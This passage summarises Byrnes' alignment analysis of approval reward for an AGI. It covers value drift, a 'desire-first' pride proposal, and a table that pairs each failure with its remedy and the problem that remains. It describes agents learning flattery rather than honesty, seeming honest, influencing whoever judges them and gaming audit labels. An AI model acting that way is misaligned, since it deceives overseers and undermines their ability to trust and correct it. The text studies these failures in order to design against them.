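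If the programmers stop the updates before this happens, the agent's world model will keep changing. It may divide "pleased" into relief, amusement, gratitude and politeness, while the old label still points to a mixture of them. Byrnes notes that an agent could transform its concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy, without any new technology.

He says he kept rejecting plans because of one half of the dilemma, then rejecting their replacements because of the other. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that people would face even without AGI, because they too must either let their values drift or fix them and risk being unable to cope with change.

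Besides the precedent of human society, Byrnes has two reasons for leaning towards continued updating. The first is that if an AGI mainly thought and gave advice, some of the upheaval from new technology would be delayed until the AGI was already helping with the problem. The second is that an AGI could use foresight to protect the values it cared about. The second reason is persuasive only if the AGI has good values to begin with, because an AGI that already mistakes flattery for approval may use its foresight to protect that mistake.

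Programmers could slow the drift by updating only on private, delayed and audited verdicts. This would also slow learning and give the agent a stronger reason to influence the few verdicts that counted.

### Pride that starts from a love of understanding

Because of these difficulties, Byrnes would rather not make the AGI's good behaviour depend mainly on winning a particular person's approval. He distinguishes two ways someone could become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, the person's friends admire connoisseurs, so he takes up wine and feels proud of it. In the "desire-first" way, he already loves wine, gets excited when someone else talks about it enthusiastically, and comes to admire that enthusiast. Approval reward then makes him proud to be someone such an enthusiast would admire.

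In an AGI, the person-first way would let programmers choose whose approval mattered, but not which behaviour earned it. Suppose they choose Hugh, the overseer, and he approves of the agent 100 times during training, 80 times when it was honest and 20 times when it told him something pleasant but untrue. The agent will tend to learn "say what Hugh will like", which accounts for all 100 approvals, rather than "be honest", which accounts for only 80.

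Programmers could try to stop the updates after the agent had learned to be honest but before it discovered flattery. Byrnes doubts that the agent would learn in that order, because he expects it to learn to seem honest first.

Only his desire-first proposal relies on cross-talk to turn an innate delight in clearing up confusion into pride in explaining things clearly. Any capable agent will avoid confusion that gets in the way of its goals, so he wants this drive for the pride it produces.

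One advantage of this proposal is that a program can measure its own prediction errors, so a reward for resolving confusion wouldn't have to depend on a guess about anyone's opinion. But the agent could avoid confusion by staying away from difficult questions, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent makes its observations easy to predict. And a love of understanding will lead to honesty with other people only if cross-talk works as Byrnes hopes.

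He would still include some approval from real people, because the AGI should share its insights with them and wanting their approval might lead it to respect their wishes. He admits that the plan is convoluted and he would never have thought of it without the human example. He also suspects that he likes it partly because it resembles his own temperament. It is his favourite option, but he writes that he hates it and expects it to fail, and that the alternatives he can think of seem even worse. Nobody has tested whether a love of understanding produces honest pride in an artificial agent.

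The table matches each failure with its remedy and the problem that would remain:

| Failure | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function can't find the concept of another person's pleasure | Label the concept inside the world model | The label may not show who is pleased, or about what |
| Reward inflates Â | Train the estimator only to predict verdicts | The agent can still choose flattering evidence |
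| The estimator learns from imagined approval | Let it learn only from real verdicts | Imagined approval can still be rewarding |
| People are polite, or the agent has misled them | Collect private verdicts after the outcome is known | Some opinions stay hidden, and some outcomes are never clear |
| Â is far too high for an unusual plan | Use several estimators and penalise disagreement | The estimators can share a mistake |
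| The agent influences the person judging its action | Ask about an action drawn separately | An action can improve people's opinion of that same action |
| Â is too high on average | Audit random cases and correct the average | Errors in particular cases remain, and the agent's choices may not change |
| Labels lose their meaning as the agent learns | Keep updating them | The agent may learn to game the new labels |
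| The agent learns to seem honest | Build pride on a love of understanding | The proposal is untested, and the love of understanding may not lead to honesty |
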